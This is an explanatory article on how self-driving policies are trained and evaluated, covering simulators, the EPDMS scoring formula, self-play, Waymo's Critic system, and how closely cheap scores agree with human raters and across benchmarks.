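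On the main test track, the policy's best laps averaged 66.2 seconds, and it strayed from the reference line by about 29 centimetres on average. A policy rewarded only for progress took 67.2 seconds and strayed by 77 centimetres. Copying the professionals apparently helped the policy drive faster as well as more like a human.

Ju and colleagues tested whether trained driving policies could help judge car set-ups, using three that a professional driver had tried and commented on. They trained a policy for each set-up, had every policy drive all three, and analysed the best 100 of 150 laps per set-up. The second set-up produced the fastest laps but also the most variable. The third was slightly slower at its best but less variable. The researchers judged the third the best compromise, which matched the driver's preference for stable, predictable cars. The policies' steering and braking were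 also consistent with his complaints about the first two set-ups.

This is weak evidence, because a random guess would pick the driver's favourite of the three set-ups one time in three. The researchers also picked the winner themselves from the policies' lap times, deciding that consistency mattered more than the fastest lap. Judging by the fastest lap would have favoured the second set-up. A further test with four set-ups on another track agreed with what race engineers expected of the two extremes, but there was no driver's verdict to compare it with.

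### A model of a careful driver

After a crash or near-miss, experts often ask whether a careful person would have avoided it. In June 2026, Waymo and the Delft University of Technology (TU Delft) published a model called the Reference Driver (ReD) that is meant to answer this question automatically. It replaces hand-written rules and people's case-by-case opinions about what a competent driver would have done. Waymo uses it to assess how well its cars avoid crashes.

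ReD uses *active inference*, a theory from neuroscience in which people act to keep surprise low. In a simulated conflict, the model repeatedly updates its beliefs about what other road users intend, registers surprise when events depart from those beliefs, and then chooses whether to brake, swerve or do both. Waymo's earlier model, NIEON, mainly covered when an attentive driver would start to react. ReD also covers what the driver does next and how the situation changes as a result. Because ReD needs no annotations, Waymo could run it on thousands of scenarios. In the van scene, a developer could vary when a pedestrian steps out and find cases where the car hits her but ReD doesn't.

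How well ReD represents real people is harder to judge, because Waymo's announcement gives no figures on how closely the model's reactions match those of human drivers. The research did appear in *Nature Communications*, and Karl Friston, the neuroscientist who created active inference, praised it. Waymo has also released the research code for non-commercial use, so outside researchers can test the model. They have good reason to do so, because Waymo helped write the standard it uses to measure its own cars, and the cars will look better than they are if the model reacts a little late.

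Waymo describes ReD as an assessment tool and doesn't say it uses ReD to train its cars. The model covers collision avoidance, so it can't be used to distinguish a smooth pass around the van from a hesitant one. But it can represent a driver who anticipates a danger and slows down before any conflict begins. The open question in the Santa Monica collision was whether the car should have slowed down earlier. Before using ReD to answer such a question, someone would have to compare the model's approach speeds with those of careful human drivers on similar streets.

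## How does a simulator take the expert's place?

A rater who compares two ways past the delivery van predicts what would happen if the car took each path and decides which outcome is better. A simulator needs a separate program for each task, and either program can be wrong while the other is right. The simulator may correctly predict that the car will spend two seconds in the oncoming lane, but penalize a pass that any rater would approve. Or its scoring rules may be sensible, but the simulated cyclist rides into the side of the car because she isn't programmed to brake.

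### Predicting what would happen

The cheapest method is *log replay*, which costs almost nothing extra if the developer already has logs. The policy drives a simulated car through a recording in which all other road users repeat what they originally did. Unlike in an open-loop test, the car goes where the policy steers it, so small errors can build up.

But the recorded road users don't react to the policy, so log replay can't show whether an oncoming driver would have made room. If the policy brakes earlier than the recorded driver did, the vehicle behind may hit the policy's car. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, therefore separated the collisions their policies caused from the rest. Policies they trained entirely in log replay caused collisions in 0.2% to 0.3% of replayed scenes, but in 0.8% to 1.2% of scenes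 when copies of the policy also drove all the other vehicles.

Other simulators reduce the street to boxes moving on a map, with a program controlling each box. The program is often the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula that keeps a vehicle at a safe distance from the one ahead. A vehicle using this formula will brake behind the self-driving car, but an oncoming one won't edge towards the kerb to let the self-driving car through.

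Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, examined all 187 collisions their policy had in 44,097 scenes from Waymax, a simulator built on Waymo's recordings. They attributed 55.6% to vehicles that followed the formula and did something the policy could not avoid, such as swerving into the car, and 41.7% to scenes that began with a collision already under way. They judged that their policy could have avoided the other five. They were assessing their own policy, but they published videos of every collision.

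Road users are very cheap to simulate as boxes. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues at Apple report that their simulator, Gigaflow, costs under $5 per million kilometres driven. At that rate, simulating the 157,561 miles that Nuro drove in California in 2025 would have cost less than $1.30. But the policy trained in Gigaflow receives only the size, position, direction and speed of each nearby road user, plus the road layout and traffic lights. Without camera images, it can't learn to recognise that somebody is about to get out of a van, though it can learn how much room to leave beside one.

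To train or test a policy that uses cameras, developers can rebuild a recorded scene in three dimensions. The usual technique, 3D Gaussian splatting, represents the scene as a huge number of small coloured blobs. Software adjusts the blobs until they reproduce the recorded images, then renders the scene from new camera positions.

Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, used such scenes to test whether a policy can recover from its own errors. Their test works like this:

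1. The policy plans the next four seconds from real camera images, and a program scores the plan.
2. The policy plans again from each of about a dozen rebuilt views. Software made these in advance, at points up to 2 metres to either side of where the human driver was four seconds later, and at various distances along the road.
3. The program scores these plans too and averages the results, giving most weight to the views closest to where the first plan would have taken the car.
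4. The final score is the first plan's score multiplied by this average.

The policy has to plan about 13 times for each eight-second scene. A closed-loop simulation of the scene would need 80 plans, one every tenth of a second. However, each scene takes one to two hours to rebuild.

To check the image quality, the researchers tested a policy trained only on real images. It scored 62.3 out of 100 on real images and 61.0 on rebuilt images from the same positions, so the rendering had little effect on its score. On rebuilt images from the shifted positions, it scored 44.2. The program that identifies roads and vehicles did almost as well on the shifted images as on the unshifted rebuilt ones, which suggests the policy had trouble with unfamiliar positions rather than with poor image quality.

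Rebuilt scenes can only show what the cameras recorded. If the original driver waited behind the van, the cameras recorded little of the road beyond it, and a policy needs images of that road once it has pulled out. The scenes are also biased towards good conditions. Cao and colleagues removed recordings with lens flare, water droplets on the camera or highly reflective surfaces such as wet roads, because these spoil the reconstruction.

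A generative model can invent the missing parts. Waymo announced its World Model in February 2026. It is based on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive 3D environments, and it produces lidar data as well as camera images. According to the company, it stays realistic on routes where a rebuilt scene would break down. Engineers can steer it in three ways:

- They can change what the car does, for instance to see whether it could safely have driven on where it actually gave way.
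- They can change the road layout, the traffic signals or what other road users do.
- They can describe the weather, the time of day or a whole new scene in words.

Waymo's examples include a tornado, an elephant and a long drive around a vehicle stopped in its lane. The model can also turn an ordinary dashcam video into a simulation of what a Waymo car's sensors would have recorded.

Long scenes take a lot of computing to generate, and their quality is harder to maintain. Waymo says a more efficient version greatly reduces the computing needed, but gives no figures for the amount or for how closely generated scenes match real ones. A developer can compare a rebuilt street with the original photographs, but has no recording of what a pedestrian would have done if the car had pulled out. A generated scene can show how the policy responds when a door opens in the car's path, but not how often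 van drivers open their doors without looking.

### Judging the result by rules

Once the simulator has predicted what the car will do, another program has to mark it. The *Extended Predictive Driver Model Score* (EPDMS), used with the NAVSIM benchmark, combines nine checks on a four-second trajectory. Several teams use slightly different versions. In Cao and colleagues' version, four of the checks are hard rules and multiply the whole score, while the other five form a weighted average:

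EPDMS = NC × DAC × DDC × TLC × (5·TTC + 5·EP + 2·LK + 2·HC + 2·EC) / 16

| Check | Possible marks | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| No at-fault collision (NC) | 0, ½ or 1 | Whether the car causes a collision |
| Drivable area (DAC) | 0 or 1 | Whether it stays on lanes, junctions and parking areas |
| Driving direction (DDC) | 0, ½ or 1 | How far it travels in an oncoming lane |
| Traffic lights (TLC) | 0 or 1 | Whether it enters a junction on red |
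| Time to collision (TTC) | 0 or 1 | Whether it always keeps a minimum predicted time from a collision |
| Progress (EP) | 0 to 1 | Its distance along the route, as a share of what a reference planner considers safely possible |
| Lane keeping (LK) | 0 or 1 | Whether it stays near the middle of its lane |
| History comfort (HC) | 0 or 1 | Whether the plan continues smoothly from the car's recent motion |
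| Extended comfort (EC) | 0 or 1 | Whether it resembles the plan made just before |

Because the hard rules multiply, a car that runs a red light gets 0 however smoothly it does so.

Two of the checks matter most at the van, and Cao and colleagues' supplement gives their thresholds. The car fails the lane-keeping check if its centre stays more than half a metre from the centre of its lane for over two continuous seconds. An earlier version of the score penalised even a momentary deviation. *DriveVLA-M0* (2026) points out that the check doesn't apply at junctions, where the data on lane centres may be unreliable.

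The driving-direction check measures how far the car travels in any one second while its centre is in the oncoming lane. Less than 2 metres gets full marks, 2 to 6 metres gets half, and more than 6 metres gets 0.

Suppose the policy passes the van at 5 metres a second, about 11 miles an hour. The middle of the car is in the oncoming lane for two seconds and well away from the middle of its own lane for three. The driving-direction mark is a half and the lane-keeping mark is 0. If everything else is perfect, the score is

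½ × (5 + 5 + 0 + 2 + 2) / 16 = 0.44

Alternatively, the policy rolls forward 8 metres and stops behind the van. If the reference planner would have covered 20 metres, the progress mark is 0.4. If nothing else goes wrong, the score is

1 × (5 + 2 + 2 + 2 + 2) / 16 = 0.81

So waiting scores much higher than passing the van, even if the road is clear and the van won't move for an hour. If the car passed at more than 6 metres a second, its driving-direction mark would be 0, and so would its whole score, as if it had run a red light. The score for waiting also depends on the reference planner, and would be a perfect 1 if that planner would also have stopped after 8 metres.

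The formula also gives a tighter pass a higher score. If the car passes the van with its centre just inside its own lane, it fails only the lane-keeping check and scores 0.88, more than for waiting. But this leaves less room beside the van's door than the pass that scored 0.44.

Cao and colleagues knew that rules like these penalize sensible driving, such as passing an obstacle through the opposite lane. They therefore added a filter that ignores a violation if the recorded human driver committed it too. In the supplement's formula, however, the filter applies only where the human's mark is 0. The table gives the scores for the same two plans after three recordings. In both recordings of a pass, the driver was far enough from the middle of her lane for long enough to fail the lane-keeping check.

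| What the recorded driver did | Score for passing at 5 m/s | Score for waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Waited behind the van | 0.44 | 0.81 |
| Passed it at 5 m/s | 0.50 | 0.81 |
| Passed it at 7 m/s | 1.00 | 0.81 |

The driver who passed at 5 metres a second got half marks for direction, so the filter leaves the policy's penalty in place. The faster driver got 0, so the filter removes the penalty for every plan in that scene, including one that stays in the oncoming lane for all four seconds. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that the filter may hide real failures, because human driving isn't always safe.

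The score was meant to measure driving by its consequences instead of its distance from a recording. But in the scene with the van, the recorded driver's choice still determines which plan scores best. A policy trained on this score would learn to wait in scenes where drivers had waited and to pass in scenes where they had passed quickly.

Other benchmarks weight driving errors differently. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues point out that CARLA penalises running a red light nearly as heavily as hitting another vehicle, while nuPlan's scoring ignores red lights but penalises hard braking. A developer who uses one of these scores as a reward is also adopting its weighting of errors.

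### Learning from copies of itself

Reinforcement learning in a simulator can be combined with imitation of recorded driving. Waymo researchers did this in *Imitation Is Not Enough* (2022) to make policies more robust in difficult scenes. According to Cornelisse and colleagues, such methods usually still rely on large amounts of human driving as their main training signal.

Gigaflow uses no human driving data. It trains through *self-play*, in which a single policy controls every road user in the simulator, including the cyclists and pedestrians, and learns from the experience of all of them. The policy starts with no driving skill, so the traffic around it starts out unskilled too and improves as the policy does.

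Cusumano-Towner and colleagues placed up to 150 road users at random on one of eight maps and gave them random destinations. Road users earn reward for reaching their destination, avoiding collisions, and staying centred in the lane and aligned with it. They lose reward for running red lights and stop signs and for harsh movements. The weights on these terms vary at random between road users, so some drive cautiously, others are likely to run red lights, and a few may drive against the traffic. The policy receives the weights of the road user it is controlling but not anyone else's, so it has to learn to handle drivers whose intentions it can't observe.

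Most of the simulated driving is uneventful, as in real logs. The researchers therefore compared each action's outcome with the policy's own value estimate and discarded samples where the two were close, which removed up to 80% of the data. Simulation produces enough hard situations that a developer can find them this way without paying anyone to look for them.

Training covered 1.6 billion kilometres, or about 9,500 years of driving. It took under ten days on one computer with eight graphics processors and cost less than $8,000 at the researchers' rate. When a blockage forced several lanes to merge into one, the vehicles got through reliably only after about 90 million kilometres of training. In another test, the finished policy overtook a vehicle that had stopped unexpectedly in the road.

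Without further training, the policy beat the best previous systems on CARLA, nuPlan and Waymax, although developers had trained or hand-built those systems for the individual benchmarks. In a long simulated test, it drove an average of more than 3 million kilometres between incidents. That figure isn't comparable to the roughly 829,000 kilometres American drivers average per police-reported crash, because the simulation surrounded the policy with copies of itself that the researchers had set to put safety first, and used smaller random disturbances than in training. Nobody had tested the policy on a road, and the researchers say that claims about the physical world must wait for such a test.

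*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes an attempt to get similar results with PufferDrive, an openly available simulator, with the aim of driving in Tartu, Estonia. The team changed parts of the training process, and its policies performed worse than Gigaflow's. Scale may therefore not be enough without the right reward and training settings.

It is debatable how much expert work the reward saves. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues call their reward minimal, but Cornelisse and colleagues count nine terms that engineers had to tune individually, and describe this kind of work as laborious and fragile. Nobody judged any of the 1.6 billion kilometres of driving, but people decided beforehand which behaviours to reward or penalise, and roughly how much.

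### Half an hour of human driving

A simpler reward can produce strange driving. A policy rewarded only for reaching its destination without crashing may learn to drive in reverse or on the wrong side of the road. When every other driver is a copy of the same policy, these habits may work well, and nothing in training discourages them.

Cornelisse and colleagues corrected this with only about 30 minutes of recorded human driving. They first trained a simple policy, the anchor, to imitate the recordings. They then trained a new policy through self-play. It received +1 for reaching the destination, −1 for a collision or leaving the road, and 0 otherwise, with a penalty for departing from what the anchor would do.

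The penalty is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. It is the sum of p ln(p/q) over all possible actions, where p is the anchor's probability of taking an action and q is the new policy's. Suppose a car is coming the other way as the policy reaches the van. The anchor would wait with probability 0.8 and pull out with probability 0.2. If the new policy gives each action a probability of 0.5, the penalty is 0.8 × ln 1.6 + 0.2 × ln 0.4, or 0.19. If it pulls out with probability 0.9, the penalty is 1.36. Training multiplies the penalty by a constant and weighs it against the reward, so the policy can still depart from the anchor where that prevents a crash.

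The penalty applies in the situations the new policy gets into, including many that the 30 minutes of recordings didn't cover. In DAgger, a person has to label such situations. Here the anchor provides the answer, though that answer may be poor in situations far from the anchor's training data.

Training used 20 billion simulated steps, about 63 years of driving, and took 15 hours on a single consumer graphics card. The researchers tested the policies by log replay in 10,000 recorded scenes kept out of training. They compared the policies with SMART, an imitation model that also had some training in simulation.

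| Training | Human driving used | Caused a collision | Left the road | Reached the goal without either problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play only | None | 2.1% | 0.6% | 96.7% |
| Self-play with anchor | 10 minutes | 1.4% | 1.4% | 94.1% |
| Self-play with anchor | 30 minutes | 0.7% | 1.4% | 96.8% |
| Self-play with anchor | 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.2% | 97.3% |
| Self-play with anchor | 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.1% | 97.6% |
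| SMART | 30 minutes | 12.5% | 16.8% | 37.9% |
| SMART | 52 days | 1.6% | 1.1% | 65.4% |

The last column counts every collision as a failure, whoever caused it.

Adding 30 minutes of human driving to the policy's training cut its collisions to a third, fewer than the imitation model had with 52 days of human driving. But the policy also left the road more than twice as often, so the share of drives without a problem hardly changed. Its score on the reward it was trained on also stayed about the same.

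The remaining collisions were much milder. With self-play alone, about 50 of 213 collisions involved a change of speed of more than 15 miles an hour, above which the risk of serious injury rises sharply. With the anchor, only about 1 of 62 did. The anchored policy also drove more slowly, taking 6.4 seconds on average to reach its destination instead of 3.8, and it kept larger gaps and gave way at junctions. In one example, the policy trained by self-play alone drives through a narrow gap, while the anchored policy waits for the traffic to pass. A rater would look for the same difference at the van.

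The 30-minute figure leaves out some of the recorded information. The simulator also took its maps, and every road user's starting position and destination, from Waymo's recordings. This information is much cheaper to collect than good driving, but it still has to be collected. On the 200 hardest scenes, the policies trained with an anchor caused collisions in 2.1% to 2.8% of cases. The other road users in the main test were replaying a log, so the test couldn't show how real drivers would have responded to the policies.

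Both self-play systems take boxes as input, so a developer still has to connect them to cameras. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) trains a policy that takes in images. It uses a form of DAgger inside self-play because reinforcement learning directly from images needs far more simulated experience. The paper reports that, after a light adjustment to how the policy processes images, the driving it learned in simulation carried over to real-world recordings. This is a step towards driving on real roads, although recordings don't react to what the car does.

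### Waymo's Driver, Simulator and Critic

Waymo has built prediction and judgement into its robotaxi system. The only public descriptions are the company's own and contain few measurements.

According to Waymo, its system has three parts, all adapted from one large base model, the Waymo Foundation Model. The Driver plans the car's path, the Simulator predicts how a scene would unfold, and the Critic evaluates the driving. The base model combines camera, lidar and radar data, and includes a vision-language model, trained with Google's Gemini, for unusual scenes such as a burning vehicle beside an otherwise clear lane.

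The base model represents a scene both as a set of learned numbers and as an explicit list of objects, their properties and the road layout. The company says the list makes large simulations efficient and gives the Critic signals that can be checked. The Simulator can also generate camera and lidar data from the list when the Driver needs images.

Waymo trains a large "teacher" version of each part, then trains a smaller "student" to reproduce its behaviour. The teachers are too slow to run in a car or to simulate and evaluate hundreds of millions of miles.

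The company describes two learning loops. The inner loop is reinforcement learning in the Simulator, with no car on the road. The outer loop starts from real driving without anyone at the wheel. For a clumsy pass around a van, it would go like this:

1. The Critic examines the logs and flags the pass, perhaps because the car hesitated halfway.
2. Waymo generates better ways of handling the same scene and trains the Driver on them.
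3. The new Driver attempts the scene and others in the Simulator, and the Critic checks whether the fault has gone.
4. If the company's safety review finds no unreasonable risk, Waymo installs the new Driver in its cars.

The Critic uses much the same criteria as the EPDMS: safety, traffic law, progress and comfort. Waymo wrote in August 2026 that the Critic reviews tens of billions of simulated miles a week, in addition to the fleet's road miles.

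In the same post, Waymo warned that without a good Critic the Driver risks "grading its own homework". Basing the Critic and the Driver on one model may bring back some of that risk. If the base model tends to miss a hand on a door handle, the Driver may pass the van too closely, the Simulator may rarely generate an opening door, and the Critic may fail to flag the pass. Adapting the model separately for each job could remove some of these shared errors, but neither post reports a test for them.

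Waymo describes checks outside the loops. In the car, a separate program compares every planned trajectory with physical limits and traffic laws and can block it. Experts also help decide whether to release a new version. Despite its many simulated miles, the company maintains that nothing can replace driving on real roads with nobody at the wheel, because that exposes the system to situations that simulators and human supervisors may mask. Waymo hasn't published how often its Critic's judgment of a piece of driving differs from a trained rater's.

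## How closely do cheap scores agree with people and with the road?

Outsiders can't examine Waymo's Critic, but they can compare each public score with human judgement and with real performance. For the first comparison, researchers show a person two plans for the same scene and count how often the score is higher for the plan the person chose. For the second, they run the same policies or scenarios in simulation and with a real car, and see whether the results match. A score can pass one comparison and fail the other. For example, a rater and a program may both give a high score to a simulated pass around the delivery van, but both scores will be wrong about the road if the real car would have taken longer to stop than the simulated one.

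The kind of disagreement matters as much as the amount, because averaging over many plans mostly cancels out random errors. Suppose a score is off by about 0.2 on each plan, too high as often as too low. If the errors are independent, the typical error of the average shrinks with the square root of the number of plans, so over 10,000 plans it is about 0.2/100, or 0.002.

*Bias* is error in a consistent direction, so averaging doesn't remove it. In the earlier example, EPDMS gave 0.44 for passing the van and 0.81 for waiting, and it would give the same scores at each of 10,000 such vans. Because this bias lowers the scores only of policies that pass, it can change how policies rank, whereas lowering every policy's score equally would not.

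### Two plans, one annotator

Song, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DriveCritic*, first checked EPDMS by scoring the human driving in NAVSIM's recordings. Trained operators drove the cars, so their driving should get nearly full marks. It averaged 0.92 on the training recordings and 0.90 on the test recordings.

The drivers scored almost perfectly on collisions and driving direction. They lost the most on progress and lane keeping, averaging 0.87 for each on the test recordings. Progress alone accounts for about four of the ten missing points, going by the formula's weights. Song and colleagues often found that people in the low-scoring scenes were driving sensibly, for example slowing down out of caution or edging out of the lane to pass a stopped vehicle.

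A policy can therefore outscore people on a rule-based test without driving better than they do. *DriveZero* (Wang, 2026) reports a planner that averaged 93.57 on nuPlan's closed-loop tests and outscored the recorded human drives on all three test sets. nuPlan's rules differ from those of EPDMS, and the planner may drive better than people in some scenes. But a planner can also gain points by braking less in scenes where a person brakes hard for a good reason.

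To find out how often EPDMS and an expert disagree, Song and colleagues built 5,730 pairs of trajectories. Each pair consists of the path a person drove and an alternative from a fixed library. They chose pairs of two kinds, both from scenes where they expected EPDMS to have trouble:

- In *lane against progress*, one path fails the lane-keeping check but gets further, and the other stays in the lane. Usually the human left the lane. The researchers added some pairs in which the human stayed in it, so that a model couldn't succeed just by choosing the path that left.
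- In *progress only*, the human was slow, the alternative gets at least 0.2 more for progress, and every other mark is perfect.

The test set had 1,166 pairs. For each pair, an annotator picked the better path without being told which one was human. The human path was picked in 608 of 663 pairs of the first kind (92%) and 304 of 503 pairs of the second (60%).

| Judge | Agreement with the annotator |
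|---|---|
| EPDMS | 41.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, untrained for this task | 48.0% |
| OpenAI o3, untrained for this task | 53.3% |
| GPT-5, untrained for this task | 55.2% |
| Image classifier trained on the pairs | 64.8% |
| DriveCritic (Qwen2.5-VL-7B after training) | 76.0% |
| *Always choosing the human path* | *78.2%* |

EPDMS's 41.4% agreement with annotators is worse than chance, largely because of how the researchers chose the pairs. In the progress-only pairs, EPDMS always favours the faster path. It is wrong whenever the annotator preferred the slower one, which limits its agreement to 40% there. In the other pairs, failing the lane-keeping check takes away 2/16 of the score, as much as losing 0.4 on progress. A path that stays in the lane behind the van therefore scores higher unless it makes much less progress. This makes the 41.4% a poor guide to how EPDMS does on ordinary driving,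 where most plans don't involve such a trade-off. The result does show that EPDMS's errors reflect a bias against leaving the lane and against slowing down.

Agreement also depends on the version of the score. Song and colleagues evidently scored the paths without Cao and colleagues' filter, which ignores violations that the human driver also committed, since the human drivers still lost points for their own lane-keeping failures. With the filter, neither path would lose points for leaving the lane in a scene where the human driver had left it. The human path would then score higher because it makes more progress, and agreement with the annotator would rise.

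The DriveCritic model is a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model that takes in images and text. It receives three camera views, a map with both paths drawn on it, the car's speed and acceleration, and the EPDMS marks for progress and lane keeping. In the first stage of training, GPT-5 was given the right answer for 1,100 pairs and wrote reasoning that led to it, and the model learned to produce similar reasoning. This raised agreement from 48.0% to 64.5%. Reinforcement learning, with a reward for choosing the labelled path, then raised it to 76.0%. A similar model trained with reinforcement learning alone reached only 46.4%.

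Hardly any of the training labels came from a person. For the lane-against-progress pairs, Song and colleagues labelled the human path as better. For the progress-only pairs, they used GPT-5 with instructions drawn from the annotator's guideline. On test pairs of this kind, its answers matched the annotator's 82% of the time, so GPT-5 may have done poorly in the main comparison partly because its prompt there didn't include the annotator's criteria.

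These labels also raise a doubt about the 76%. A judge that always chose the human path would have agreed with the annotator more often than DriveCritic did. DriveCritic's input doesn't identify the human path, but most of its training labels favoured that path, so it may have learned to recognise recorded paths as well as good driving. Testing it on pairs in which neither path came from a person would separate these two abilities.

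Song and colleagues tested whether the order of the two paths affected the model's choice. Swapping the paths changed its answer on 18% of the pairs. It was right once and wrong once on each of those pairs, which implies that it was right on about 82% of the pairs where its answer stayed the same. Asking twice, with the order swapped, is therefore a cheap way to find less reliable answers.

The paper's main author labelled all the test pairs and discarded those that were too ambiguous. Nobody measured how often a second expert would agree. In Helou and colleagues' study, the median annotator matched the crowd's judgement on 84% of pairs. If experts differ that much here, 76% is not far below what a person would achieve, although experts should agree more often once the ambiguous pairs are removed. The model also receives no video, so it can misjudge changing scenes, such as when a traffic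 light is about to turn.

### Predicting a simulated drive

To test whether a cheap score predicts driving performance, researchers usually score a set of policies on recorded data, let each one drive, and calculate the *correlation* between the scores and the driving results. A correlation of 1 means that the two rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that one doesn't help predict the other. Squaring the ordinary (Pearson) correlation gives the share of the variation in one that a straight line could predict from the other. In nearly all of these studies, the policies drive in a simulator.

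Distance from a recorded path does badly in such comparisons. KE:SAI's *Making Progress Measurable* (2026), from a research group that helped create NAVSIM, gives an example in which the recorded driver was driving at 100 kilometres an hour. A plan that stays in the lane at 70 has an average displacement error of 18.75 metres, because it falls another 8.3 metres behind the recorded car every second. A plan that keeps the original speed but swerves 1.8 metres to the right, off the road, has an error of 0.90 metres.

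A policy can score well on distance from the recorded path without any view of the road. *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2024) followed up a finding that a simple network could match the best planners on nuScenes, a widely used set of recorded drives, using only the car's own motion and no information about other vehicles.

In an early study in 2018, Codevilla and colleagues found only a limited correlation between prediction errors on recorded data and success in CARLA. According to *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar, 2025), the test was also easy. It used CARLA's two simplest towns and recorded only whether the car completed its route, and the analysis covered only steering. Two measures looked promising. One sorts steering into left, straight and right and counts mismatches with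 the human driver. The other counts a steering angle as wrong if it differs from the driver's by more than a tenth.

Aich and colleagues repeated the comparison on 36 longer routes with 82 versions of a driving model. The first measure had a correlation of 0.22 with CARLA's driving score, and the second had a correlation of 0.56. The best of the older measures reached about 0.61.

Their own measure gives more weight to errors made when the policy is unsure. The policy predicts an action for the same recorded frame several times, with different parts of its network randomly switched off each time. If the predictions vary a lot, as they might beside the van, an error on that frame counts for more. On an empty road they hardly vary, so the thousands of easy frames no longer outweigh the few hard ones. This raised the correlation to 0.69, and to 0.80 when several separately trained networks made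 the predictions. But a correlation of 0.69 leaves about half of the variation in driving scores unexplained. The 82 versions were also closely related, since many were the same network saved at different points in training or run with some of its parts switched off.

Scores based on consequences have done better. *NAVSIM* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2024) found that the PDM score, the predecessor of EPDMS with five checks instead of nine, predicted closed-loop results in the nuPlan simulator better than nuPlan's own open-loop score did. Cao and colleagues then tested their pseudo-simulation, which adds a second round of planning, on 83 planners. Its correlation with nuPlan's closed-loop score was 0.89, compared with 0.83 for scoring a single plan, so the second round raised the share of variance explained from about 70% to 80%. Displacement error had almost no correlation with the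 closed-loop score.

These figures compare two similar simulators. In both, the other vehicles follow the Intelligent Driver Model. If real drivers behave differently from that model, both simulators will have the same error, and comparing them won't reveal it.

The comparison also left out some useful parts of pseudo-simulation. nuPlan gives its planners the exact positions of other road users, so the 83 planners never used the rebuilt camera images. Cao and colleagues dropped the checks for traffic lights, lane keeping and extended comfort because nuPlan has no closed-loop equivalents. A developer therefore can't use the correlation of 0.89 to judge the lane-keeping check, one of the two checks that caused most of the trouble at the van.

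A correlation also depends on which planners are included. Ten of the 83 were baselines that follow a constant motion regardless of what is in front of them. Almost any sensible score will separate these from a competent planner, but separating two good planners is harder. The simulator matters too. When Aich and colleagues tried the PDM score in CARLA, it predicted driving less well than it had in nuPlan.

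### Do benchmarks rank systems alike?

Benchmarks that all measure good driving should put the same systems near the top. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) collected published results for eight systems on both NAVSIM and Bench2Drive. According to the survey *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), the first version of NAVSIM is best seen as an open-loop test, because the policy plans once and nothing in the scene reacts. Bench2Drive is a closed-loop test in CARLA.

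| System | PDM score on NAVSIM | Rank | Driving score on Bench2Drive | Rank | Squared difference in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveSuprim | 93.5 | 1 | 83.0 | 2 | 1 |
| SparseDriveV2 | 92.0 | 2 | 89.2 | 1 | 1 |
| SafeDrive | 91.6 | 3 | 66.8 | 5 | 4 |
| VADv2 | 89.3 | 4 | 76.2 | 3 | 1 |
| Hydra-NeXt | 88.6 | 5 | 73.9 | 4 | 1 |
| WoTE | 88.3 | 6 | 61.7 | 6 | 0 |
| Hydra-MDP | 86.5 | 7 | 60.0 | 7 | 0 |
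| UniAD | 83.4 | 8 | 45.8 | 8 | 0 |

The *Spearman correlation* compares only the rankings. For n systems it is 1 − 6D/(n(n² − 1)), where D is the sum of the squared differences in rank. Here D is 8, so the correlation is

1 − (6 × 8)/(8 × 63) = 0.90

The correlation across all the systems is high, mostly because the three weakest each have the same rank on both benchmarks. Among the top five, the sum of squared rank differences (D) is still 8, and the correlation drops to 0.60. Developers usually have to choose between fairly good systems, and the two benchmarks agree much less on how those rank.

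Wang and colleagues also compared each component of the PDM score with the driving score. The correlation was 0.83 for progress but only 0.45 for avoiding collisions. The lower correlation doesn't mean that collisions matter less, because all eight systems scored between 97.8 and 99.5 for avoiding them, too narrow a range to distinguish the systems well.

SafeDrive had the best safety marks on NAVSIM but came fifth on Bench2Drive. Wang and colleagues attribute this to its caution, because Bench2Drive penalizes slow driving. There is some reason to doubt this explanation, because in their own data VADv2 and Hydra-NeXt made less progress than SafeDrive on NAVSIM but still beat it on Bench2Drive. They also state that the scoring protocol they used for this comparison reports slow driving separately instead of deducting it from the driving score.

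Wang and colleagues report a correlation of −0.36 between displacement error and driving score across seven systems. The correlation should be negative, since smaller errors should go with better driving. Their published results give about −0.14, but with so few systems neither figure can be distinguished from zero. They also mention work by Waymo in which open-loop error predicted closed-loop failures among models that shared one design and differed only in size and training data. A cheap score may therefore be a better guide to the next version of a developer's own policy than to a competitor's.

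Developers have often tuned a separate version of a design for each benchmark, and when they do, a comparison like this one ranks designs and training methods rather than finished policies. In November 2026 KE:SAI released a model that avoids this problem and described it in *An Open Recipe for End-to-End Driving Policies that Generalize across Benchmarks*. It is a small, camera-only policy trained in under a day on about 1,800 hours of public driving data, and KE:SAI tested it with the same weights on six benchmarks. KE:SAI reports that the policy did about as well on each as the best published policy trained only by imitation and without tuning for the benchmark. In AlpaSim, a closed-loop simulator with realistic camera images, it beat two versions of NVIDIA's Alpamayo, the first of which was trained on 80,000 hours of driving.

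One set of weights can do well on all six benchmarks, which suggests that they have something in common. It doesn't show that they rank policies the same way. Testing that would require running several policies on every benchmark, each with fixed weights, whereas KE:SAI's model only had to match the best policy for each benchmark. Each benchmark also has its own measure, so an 80 on one isn't comparable with an 80 on another. KE:SAI's release includes a tool that runs a policy on all six with one command, which should make it much easier to compare their rankings.

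For now, a developer who combines benchmark scores partly chooses the winner by deciding how much each benchmark counts. Suppose one policy scores 90 on the first benchmark and 60 on the second, and another scores 80 and 72. The second policy wins on a plain average, by 76 to 75. If the first benchmark counts double, the first policy wins, by 80 to about 77. KE:SAI is exploring *item response theory*, a method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of each task and the ability of each system together. This would make the combination less arbitrary, but it couldn't correct a bias that all the benchmarks share.

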